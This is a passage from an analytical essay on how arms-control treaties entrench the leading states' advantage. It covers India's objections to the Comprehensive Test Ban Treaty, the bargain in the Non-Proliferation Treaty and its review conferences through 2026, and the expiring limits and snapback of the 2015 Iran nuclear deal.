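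Her second objection was to the word "explosions" in the draft's ban. India wanted to delete it so that the ban would also cover subcritical experiments and computer simulation, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. Ghose called the text a "nuclear weapon test explosion ban treaty", not a comprehensive one, and is quoted in Green Left's *India blamed, but US continues nuclear proliferation* as saying that it reflected the "technological preferences of the nuclear weapons states". The wording was the source of the unequal effect, because it forbade the method India would need and allowed the ones the experienced states had moved to. But no inspector could have verified a ban on computer simulation, so India's version would have been very hard to enforce.

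In June India added a third argument, its own national security, and announced that it would not sign. Ghose said India could not accept that some countries might legitimately rely on nuclear weapons while others were denied the same right.

The United States answered that the ban would restrain the nuclear powers too, by "fending off" new types of weapon. The treaty's organisation still makes this case, listing upgrades to existing arsenals and more advanced generations of weapons among the things the ban curbs (CTBTO, 2026). Some of the treaty's opponents have effectively agreed. The Congressional Research Service cites a former Trump administration official who argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to maintain its "technical and numerical superiority". That advice would make little sense if simulation could completely replace testing.

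So the leading states gave something up, but a ban on new designs for everyone also lets the states with the best existing designs keep them. The American answer at least partly addressed India's fear that the nuclear powers would keep improving their weapons, but not its complaint about their lead.

American officials also questioned India's motives. John Holum, head of the US arms control agency, told the conference that the threat to the treaty "masquerades as even deeper devotion to arms control", Outlook India reported. The US ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, said India opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). India's tests in May 1998 suggest that Ledogar was largely right. But the tests do not refute Ghose's argument about unequal effects, because states that want to develop nuclear weapons lose the most from a test ban.

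### The list of 44

The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states, all with some nuclear capability, have ratified it. India is on the list, which Atomic Archive's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996)* reproduces. The clause entered the draft on 28 June 1996, after India announced that it would not sign. In August, Ghose told the conference that the clause's sponsors wanted to impose obligations on India and that no sovereign country should lose its right of voluntary consent, according to a United Nations press release (1996).

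The clause did not legally bind India, which could still refuse to join and remain free to test. But its refusal would keep the treaty from taking effect for every other state, and India would be blamed. India blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and won by 158 votes to 3. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

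The list was meant to bring every state with nuclear capability under the ban at once, but it also gave each of the 44 states equal power to delay the ban. The US Senate used that power in October 1999, when it rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

### The treaty in 2026

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it. The treaty still needs ratification by nine of the 44 states required for it to enter into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023. Vladimir Putin had suggested doing so to mirror the American position. This was an argument from formal equality, and Russia gave up no right it was using.

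Although the treaty is not in force, nuclear testing has almost stopped. The CTBTO counts 10 occasions of testing since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before. Only North Korea has openly tested this century.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the State Department's senior arms control official, explained what Trump meant. He accused Russia of tests that produced a chain reaction and China of a concealed nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. China's ambassador in Vienna denied the accusation against China in an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic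 data from that date inconclusive. On-site inspections might settle such a dispute, but the CTBT allows them only once it is in force.

The United States had taken no active steps towards explosive testing by September 2026, according to Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. Later that month the US nuclear security agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In October the Trump administration was also pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

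### How a ban preserves a lead

Suppose state A has carried out 1,000 nuclear tests and state B has carried out one, and each plans ten more. A ban cancels ten tests on each side and keeps the ratio between their totals at 1,000 to 1. Without the ban, A would have reached 1,010 tests and B 11, a ratio of about 92 to 1. B's loss is probably greater than the change in ratio alone, because a state usually learns more from its second test than from its thousand-and-first.

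A ban on an activity preserves a lead only as long as the earlier results last and their owner can use them without repeating the activity. A halt in building warships preserves a lead until the ships wear out. Nuclear test records don't wear out, although the people who understand them retire. The lead also shrinks if a latecomer can steal the results, get them from an ally or gain the same knowledge another way.

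States that expect such a ban have a reason to test before it begins, as France and China did, or to stay out of it until they have what they need. India tested several devices in May 1998 and then declared its own moratorium, but it still has not signed the treaty.

Lifting a test ban helps latecomers more. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in November 2025 that renewed American testing would let Russia and China test too and catch up with the United States, which has more test data and much better computers. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) made the same prediction. They were arguing against new tests, so they had reason to stress the danger, but their case depends on the advantage that Wang and Ghose had complained about.

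## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a disarmament promise from the nuclear powers

A treaty can also impose an unequal limit openly and promise that the other parties will follow, as the Treaty of Versailles did in 1919. Part V cut the German army to 100,000 men, and its preamble, reproduced in Harvard Law School's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), said this would make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". Germany had offered to abolish conscription if other states did the same within two years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*. The Allies replied that German disarmament was one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction, but that Germany had to disarm before them and without conditions, and they set no date for their own cuts.

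The missing date later gave Germany its best argument. In September 1932 it refused to attend the disarmament conference in Geneva until the other powers recognised its equal rights. Britain conceded in November that the limits on Germany were supposed to come before general ones, and in December Britain, France and Italy accepted the German claim, according to a chronology on ibiblio. But the plan offered in 1933 postponed real equality until the end of a second four-year period, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Germany Quits League and Arms Conference*. Adolf Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference that October, complaining in a manifesto, quoted in Papers Past's *Crisis in Europe*, that other nations would not fulfil their treaty pledges. Hitler wanted a war of conquest and would have rearmed anyway, but the broken promise gave him an excuse that the British government had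 already half accepted.

### Two classes and a cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, made a similar promise to almost the whole world. Its text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides the parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states must not make or receive them. The nuclear powers therefore keep their advantage, while the other parties give up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons. A confidential American briefing published by the National Security Archive called these two articles the core of the treaty.

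The United States and the Soviet Union settled both articles between themselves, according to the PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025). In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. According to the U.S. State Department, the committee had five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight non-aligned members, although France did not attend.

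Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition names no country, but only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met it. These are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council today. The cut-off date fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could rush to qualify in the way that France and China later rushed to finish their tests before the test ban.

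The date also shut out India, which first tested in 1974 and could join only by giving up its weapons. An amendment could move the date, but Article VIII requires the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. Non-nuclear states objected to this veto, according to a declassified US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025).

American officials knew that states without nuclear weapons would see the treaty as giving them a lower rank. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015) recounts that in March 1967 Walt Rostow, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador that it was not easy to get nations to accept "third-class nuclear status". Italy complained of "second-class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Franz Josef Strauss, a West German minister,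 called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". The drafters responded to such complaints with concessions on technology, inspection, disarmament and the treaty's duration.

### Peaceful technology

Article IV offsets the treaty's unequal limits on nuclear weapons. It confirms every party's "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and gives all parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

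The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 contained a right to share in nuclear knowledge but no duty to provide it. Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador, wanted the text to say that parties able to help "have the duty to contribute". According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967), he argued that states that gave up certain experiments for all time should receive the scientific benefits of those experiments in return. The final version says that parties able to help "shall also co-operate in contributing", which is a softer obligation.

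The nuclear powers refused to commit to a specific amount of this help. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that they sell nuclear fuel to other states below the market price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN fund for developing countries. The American government thought this was too much to give in exchange for wider membership, and the Soviet government also disliked the proposal.

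Article V also promised the non-nuclear states cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for very large construction projects. Castañeda said this question worried those states more than any other. No international service for such explosions ever developed, so the nuclear powers had to do almost nothing to fulfill the promise.

Article IV, which protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, has mattered more, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. According to the National Security Archive, American officials warned when the treaty was new that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" while in the treaty and then leave. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal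 in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Iran has stayed in the treaty and relies on Article IV to defend its right to enrich uranium.

### Voluntary inspection

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept *safeguards*, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their civil nuclear material. It places no similar requirement on the nuclear-weapon states. West Germany and other members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, feared that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also expected France, a Euratom member with nuclear weapons, to gain a commercial advantage because it would escape inspection. Records released by the U.S. State Department (2018) list German, Italian and Japanese objections to the safeguards terms under discussion in September 1967.

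The American government asked Britain to join it in voluntarily opening civil nuclear plants to IAEA inspection. President Johnson announced the American offer, which excluded only activities of direct importance to national security, on 2 December 1967, and Britain made its own offer within days. The Soviet Union refused to admit any inspectors. According to the agency's history, the United States could do nothing more about the charge of discrimination if it still wanted a treaty.

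Inspectors at an American power station could not prevent the United States from getting nuclear weapons, because it already had tens of thousands. The American and British offers to accept inspections had a commercial and political purpose. Firms in both countries would run the same risk of losing secrets as their German and Japanese competitors, and the two governments could say that they asked other states to accept only what they would accept themselves.

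In practice the burden stayed unequal. West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, but the American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1980. The IAEA may choose which of the listed American plants to inspect, and with a limited budget it has chosen few, whereas Germany and Japan must accept safeguards on all their plants. The American offer probably helped the German and Japanese governments defend the treaty at home, though Japan also held out for inspection terms as favourable as Euratom's.

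### How the disarmament article lost its details

The August 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as an intention. India and Sweden had proposed package deals that would tie non-proliferation to specific measures, such as a complete test ban and an end to producing material for bombs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union answered, according to Harries, that insisting on these measures would make a treaty impossible.

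Castañeda accepted their point. He told the committee that demanding specific disarmament measures would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of the treaty. The nuclear powers could promise to hold talks among themselves, though not that the talks would succeed. He therefore proposed a legal duty to negotiate, which became Article VI after considerable changes.

| | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | Article VI as signed, 1968 |
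|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | "Each nuclear-weapon State Party" | "Each of the Parties" |
| How | "in good faith with all speed and perseverance" | "in good faith" |
| Towards what | "further agreements" | "effective measures" |
| Nuclear measures named | A ban on all tests, an end to making nuclear weapons, the liquidation of stockpiles, and the removal of nuclear weapons and their delivery systems from arsenals | An end to the nuclear arms race "at an early date", and nuclear disarmament |

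Both versions also mention a treaty on general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of most other weapons too. Critics could have checked progress against each item on Mexico's list, but the final text gives them little to check. The first row shows a less obvious change. The drafters placed the duty on every party, which made Article VI formally equal, although a state without nuclear weapons has none to negotiate away. Here the equal wording helped the leading states, which can respond to criticism by saying that disarmament is everyone's job.

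The draft grew from eight articles to eleven by early 1968, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. Sweden won a small concession, and Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, credits it with the explicit reference to "nuclear disarmament". Sweden's ambassador, Alva Myrdal, had by then conceded that naming specific measures "would be counterproductive". India continued to demand specific measures and rejected the treaty.

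Castañeda himself called a duty of this kind an "imperfect obligation", because a state would face no penalty for breaking it. Most non-nuclear states accepted it anyway. According to Harries, they thought it unjust to divide states into two classes but feared the spread of nuclear weapons more.

### The 25-year term

The superpowers wanted a permanent treaty, which Italy's ambassador in Geneva called an "iron corset". Italy and Japan suggested letting a party leave if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament within five years, but the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the Italians that Moscow would never agree.

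Under the compromise in Article X.2, a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The article did not list ending the treaty among the choices, so it was not a sunset clause. But the non-nuclear states had a large majority, so they would decide how long the nuclear powers' privilege lasted. Harries describes the 25-year term as a political "pressure valve" that let the non-nuclear states' sacrifice look at least partly conditional.

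Article VIII provides for a review conference after five years, and for others at five-year intervals if most parties want them. British officials planned to tell the West Germans that the reviews would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones. Myrdal asked what would happen if a review reached an unsatisfactory verdict. Sweden tried and failed to make slow disarmament an explicit ground for withdrawal. The treaty gives the reviews no power to impose anything.

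### The promises of 1995 and 2000

The treaty's parties had to decide on its extension in April and May 1995. More than 100 states, a majority, backed a Canadian proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely, but its supporters wanted to avoid a divisive vote. South Africa, which had built and then dismantled its own nuclear weapons, proposed that a set of principles accompany the extension.

The conference adopted the package without a vote on 11 May. America's Best History describes it as three decisions and a resolution. The first decision strengthened the reviews. The second promised a comprehensive test ban by 1996, early talks on a treaty against producing material for bombs, and continuing efforts to cut nuclear arsenals. The third extended the NPT indefinitely. The resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

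The 1995 extension made the treaty permanent at once but let the nuclear powers fulfil their promises later, much as the Allies had arranged in 1919. The nuclear powers signed the test ban by the 1996 deadline, but it has never entered into force. No treaty restricts the production of bomb material, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. By agreeing to a permanent treaty, the non-nuclear states gave up their best means of pressure, but they also wanted the greater confidence it gave them that their neighbours would not build bombs.

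In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted the promise more strictly than the drafters had written it. In an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the judges held unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and complete them, as Timerbaev, a former Soviet diplomat, notes in his history of the treaty. Critics reply that Article VI requires only negotiations. The drafting history supports them, because Castañeda expressly accepted that the nuclear powers could not promise to reach agreements.

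Advisory opinions are not legally binding. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear bombs, later brought cases against Britain, India and Pakistan over the duty to negotiate. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found no existing legal dispute, so it never decided whether the countries had breached that duty.

The 2000 review conference set out 13 practical steps towards disarmament, which came closer to the kind of list Mexico had wanted in 1967. The table compares some of the main steps with what had happened by December 2026.

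| Step agreed in 2000 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bring the comprehensive test ban into force early | Still not in force |
| Hold no nuclear tests until then | None of the five has openly tested |
| Finish a treaty on bomb material within five years | No treaty |
| Bring START II into force and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | START II never took effect, and the United States left the other treaty in 2002 |
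| An "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals | All five still have them |

The steps were political commitments with no legal force of their own. The American government under President George W. Bush stopped supporting several of them, and the 2005 review conference ended without agreement on a substantive text.

### The review conferences since 2010

Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so one determined state can prevent agreement. Only one of the last four has succeeded.

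| Conference | Outcome | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Agreed a 64-point action plan and a 2012 meeting on a Middle East zone | The meeting did not take place |
| 2015 | No agreed document | The United States blocked a new plan for a conference on the zone |
| 2022 | No agreed document | Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No agreed document | The United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence about Iran |

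The 2026 review conference ended in New York on 22 May after four weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), paragraph 15 of the conference's draft text said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on keeping this wording. Iran refused to accept it and complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, so no state formally blocked it.

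The sentence would have added no legal duty, since Article II already forbids Iran to make or receive nuclear weapons. It would have singled out one country for a duty that almost every other party shares. Many delegations wanted the conference to express concern about IAEA findings that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. But a government can object to being the only country named in a text even when the rule is general, as Adenauer did in 1954.

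Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry said the lack of a conference document was no tragedy (RIA Novosti, *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО*, 2026). The head of the Russian delegation pointed to Israeli and American actions in an interview with Chernenko (*Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, 2026).

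None of the three conferences failed mainly because of Article VI. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that each deadlocked over a single regional issue and that future conferences should not focus on such issues. This is evidence against the claim that anger over disarmament keeps causing the reviews to fail. The evidence is limited, however, because under consensus the outcome depends on the most stubborn government, so we can infer little from it about the other governments' complaints. The 2015 dispute also concerned a promise that had helped secure the treaty's 1995 extension. Six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found divisions over disarmament, as well as over non-proliferation and peaceful technology.

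### Whether the nuclear powers kept the promise

When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the world had just under 40,000 nuclear warheads, by common estimates. The number peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,000 by 2026, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling. That is roughly 83 percent below the peak and 70 percent below the 1968 level.

Defenders of the nuclear powers cite these reductions. On the day the treaty opened for signature, Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to discuss limiting strategic weapons, and those talks led to SALT. According to the Acronym Institute, Britain told the other parties in the mid-1990s that it was "fully committed" to practical disarmament measures, including negotiations in good faith, and that nuclear disarmament remained its ultimate goal.

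The timing makes it hard to credit Article VI for the cuts. For sixteen years after the treaty took effect, the parties that had promised to end the arms race "at an early date" added about 30,000 warheads to the world total. The total fell when Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and the Cold War ended. The United States and Russia have made nearly all the reductions. China's arsenal has grown from a few dozen warheads in the late 1960s to more than 600. Since February 2026, no treaty has limited American or Russian nuclear forces.

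India has long argued that the promise only disguised a permanent privilege. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in a 1998 essay, published a few months after India's nuclear tests. He argued that the five nuclear powers could not treat nuclear weapons as legitimate for themselves and illegitimate for everyone else. The treaty does divide states into two classes and sets no timetable for disarmament, although India, as its critics said, wanted weapons of its own.

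Ten years later, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls agreed to let India buy civil nuclear technology without joining the NPT. India kept its nuclear weapons and gained access to much of what Article IV offers to states that renounce them.

Other critics wrote a treaty without the two classes. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids every party to make, possess, use or threaten to use them. A nuclear-armed state may join if it follows a timetable for destroying its arsenal. The treaty is formally equal, but like the total ban China proposed in 1963, it would require its supporters to give up very little and the nuclear powers a great deal. More than 70 states have joined, and none of them has nuclear weapons. The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of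 nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

When the United States and the Soviet Union promised disarmament in the NPT, they probably meant to slow the arms race, with abolition as a distant hope at most. They did negotiate limits, as Article VI requires, and American officials were already discussing freezes and partial cuts while they drafted the treaty, so the charge that the nuclear powers never meant their promise is too broad. But the two governments refused to tie the treaty to any specific measure, and the proposals under discussion would have left both with large arsenals.

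### Pressure, guarantees and shared interest

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation in which Article VI matters much less. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), they treat the NPT as a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both gained from keeping the number of nuclear powers small and each used their influence over other states to get them to join.

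The records support part of this. The superpowers wrote the core articles together and kept cooperating after the treaty took effect. At Vladivostok in 1974, Ford proposed "a major effort to get the laggards to sign". Brezhnev said he fully agreed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Ford suggested leaving the work to Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador. South Korea ratified the following year, when the American government was worried about South Korean interest in nuclear weapons.

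Security guarantees also helped. West Germany and Japan called for disarmament while seeking firm American nuclear protection, and both joined. India asked for protection against China, but according to the agency's history, Rusk was unwilling to risk a nuclear war with the Soviet Union merely to get India's signature. India stayed out. This one case doesn't prove that a guarantee would have changed India's mind, especially since India also wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

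Pressure and guarantees do not explain every country's decision to join. Sweden joined even though it had no formal alliance and had seriously considered building a bomb. Many countries with no prospect of building one also joined. For them, the treaty's main benefit was that their neighbours gave up nuclear weapons too, and this benefit did not depend on whether the five nuclear powers disarmed.

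The membership figures also suggest that Article VI does little to keep states in the treaty. Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* counts 191 members, including North Korea, whose status is disputed. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined. Members stayed while the world's arsenals almost doubled, and no state has left over the nuclear powers' failure to disarm.

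West Germany, Japan and Italy already had American protection, but they still demanded that the nuclear powers commit to disarmament before they would sign, because their leaders, like Kato in 1921, had to justify their country's lower rank to people at home. Harries judges that without Article VI it would have been extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to get enough non-nuclear states to sign.

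## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal: limits that expire

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into two classes indefinitely, because its parties made the treaty permanent in 1995. A *sunset clause* ends an unequal limit on a fixed date, so the lagging state's government can tell its citizens when the country's lower status will end. Critics there then have to argue for giving up the deal's benefits now to gain equal treatment a few years sooner. The leading states get the limit for a known period, during which they may come to trust the other government or at least prepare for the limit's end.

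Iran had renounced nuclear weapons when it joined the NPT, so its dispute with other governments was mainly about *enrichment*, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. This is usually done by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, fuel for most power stations is 3 to 5 percent, and bomb material is about 90 percent. Iran had built its main enrichment plants in secret, and from 2006 the UN Security Council ordered it to stop enriching. Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which are also non-nuclear-weapon states, enriched uranium too, but the Council had not ordered them to stop.

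On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the others lifted nuclear-related sanctions. Before the sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, Iran eliminated 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016).

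### The limits and their dates

Most of the time limits ran from that January day, as specified in EEAS's *Nuclear-related measures*, the European Union's copy of the technical annex. The table's terms come from the full text in USIP's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015). The IR-1 was Iran's oldest centrifuge, and the IR-6 and IR-8 were much faster designs.

| What the deal covered | Terms | Duration | End date |
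|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal | All provisions still in force by then lapse | 10 years from October 2015 | 18 October 2025 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1 machines, all at the Natanz plant | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Centrifuge research with uranium | Four advanced types only, with tests of up to 30 IR-6 and 30 IR-8 machines from mid-2024 | 10 years | January 2026 |
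| Production of IR-6 and IR-8 machines for later use | From January 2024, up to 200 of each a year, without rotors | Years 9 and 10 | January 2026, then complete machines at the same rate |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Enriched uranium stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years | January 2031 |
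| Inspectors' access | Daily visits to Natanz on request, and a fast procedure for disputes over other sites | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotors and bellows | Cameras and seals | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | Checks on all that Iran produced or bought | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's right to inspect | Iran applies it at once and seeks ratification by October 2023 | No end date | None |

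Under the deal, Iran would have regained its standing at the UN before the limits on its enrichment ended. The Security Council would take the Iranian nuclear issue off its agenda when Resolution 2231 expired, according to a 2015 UN press release. The cap on centrifuges would end three months later, and the caps on enrichment level and stockpile would end more than five years later. Those last two caps did much to keep Iran away from a bomb, because the 300 kg of low-enriched gas it was allowed is well under half of what one weapon would require.

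The limits were set to expire on fixed dates, regardless of Iran's conduct. Some sanctions relief would come sooner if the IAEA concluded early that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but an unfavourable report could not delay any expiry date. Under the deal's *review clause*, the parties' foreign ministers were to meet at least every two years to reconsider the terms, but they would decide by consensus, so Iran could block an extension.

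### What the text gave Iran

In the fourth paragraph, the other parties promised that, after successful implementation, they would treat Iran's programme "in the same manner as that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state party". Iran would then have formal equality with countries such as Japan and Brazil, but not with the nuclear powers.

A later paragraph provided that the deal's terms "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state" or for rights under the NPT. Iran could therefore accept a cap of 3.67 percent without conceding that the NPT already required one. The clause also helped the American government, which did not want other countries to cite Iran's centrifuges as a reason to have their own. The London Treaty's no-prejudice clause had served roughly the same purpose for the naval ratios.

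The deal also presented the limits as Iran's own decision. It described them as "voluntary measures" and as part of "Iran's long term plan". Iran would submit the plan to the IAEA, which would check it each year. Adenauer had presented Germany's arms limits the same way in 1954. As in Germany's case, the choice was less free than it looked, because Iran would have got no sanctions relief without the measures.

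### A right to enrich

Iran had long claimed that the NPT gave it a right to enrich uranium, which the American government denied. The treaty's Article IV protects peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment. The 2015 negotiators did not settle the question. They promised Iran full use of its "right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the NPT, and separately set out how much uranium it may enrich.

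The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* shows that the interim agreement of November 2013 had already used the same phrase about nuclear energy, followed by a reference to a "mutually defined enrichment programme". Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, told Iranians that the other powers had recognised their right to enrich. The US secretary of state, John Kerry, said the agreement contained no such right. Both claims had some basis in the text, which referred to a right to nuclear energy and to an enrichment programme that the parties had to define together.

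The ambiguity mattered little while the caps were in force, because Iran could run 5,060 centrifuges on either reading, but it would have mattered a great deal after they ended. The preface described a gradual evolution of Iran's programme "to a commercial programme for exclusively peaceful purposes", but did not specify its size. On Iran's reading, it could then have built up the programme without anyone's permission. The United States could have replied that enrichment had only ever been a concession, and it took that position in 2025 when it demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether.

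### The argument over expiry

Critics objected that Iran could obey every limit, wait, and still end up close to a bomb. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American research group, warned that Iran could start stockpiling IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges in year eight and would have a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended.

By a rough estimate from the production limits in the table, Iran could have 800 centrifuges in storage by January 2026, after making 200 of each type a year for two years. If each did the work of six IR-1s, which is plausible for the IR-6, they would equal 4,800 IR-1s and nearly double Iran's capacity. They would still need rotors, the parts that spin, and Iran would have to keep them under IAEA seal until its plan called for them. The larger risk would come after 2031, when no cap would remain on the number of centrifuges, the level of enrichment or the stockpile.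 Nuclear weapons would still be illegal for Iran, but it might be able to make the material for one faster than other governments could respond.

The deal's defenders replied that Iran was unlikely to accept a permanent cap that applied to no other country. It had defied the Security Council's demand to stop enriching uranium since 2006, and had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 despite growing sanctions. The defenders also pointed out that inspectors would stay after the caps ended. Monitoring would continue for another five years for centrifuge parts and another ten for uranium ore, and the Additional Protocol had no end date. Iran could therefore expand its programme but would find it hard to hide a second one.

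Inspections could outlast the caps only if the deal survived. Paragraph 26 records Iran's warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", which covered monitoring as well as the caps. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, when the caps on enrichment level and stockpile still had almost ten years to run.

### The American withdrawal

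The expiry dates were one of President Donald Trump's main complaints about the deal. In January 2018 he asked the European parties to agree to a supplement that would make the limits on Iran permanent. American officials later said those talks failed mainly over the expiry dates. On 8 May 2018 Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. He also objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, so it is unclear whether permanent limits would have kept him in the deal.

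Iran was observing the limits at the time. A UN report from 2017, which Iran Watch reproduces, found no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed for enrichment at Natanz, no enrichment above 3.67 percent and none at Fordow. The centrifuge rules were not due to begin easing for more than five years.

Trump had left the deal partly because he thought its limits would end too soon, but his departure led Iran to abandon them much earlier. Iran stayed within the caps for another year, hoping that European trade would replace what it had lost, and then began to exceed them in steps. It passed the 3.67 percent enrichment cap in July 2019, eleven and a half years before the deal would have allowed. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium at that level.

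### The October 2025 deadline

The UN sanctions could return by a procedure called *snapback*. A party that accused another of seriously failing to meet its commitments first had to spend about five weeks in talks. It could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it adopted none, the old sanctions came back. This reversed the usual effect of the veto. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions, because any permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution continuing the relief.

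The snapback power was due to end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. This expiry date was supposed to make Iran's lower status tolerable, but it also gave France, Britain and Germany a reason to use the power before they lost it. They notified the Council on 28 August, accusing Iran of violating the deal. Russia and China proposed extending the resolution's ten-year term to 18 April 2026, which would have kept Iran on the Council's agenda six months longer but allowed more time for talks. The draft failed by 4 votes to 9 with 2 abstentions, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, and the sanctions returned the next day, about three weeks before the resolution was due to expire.

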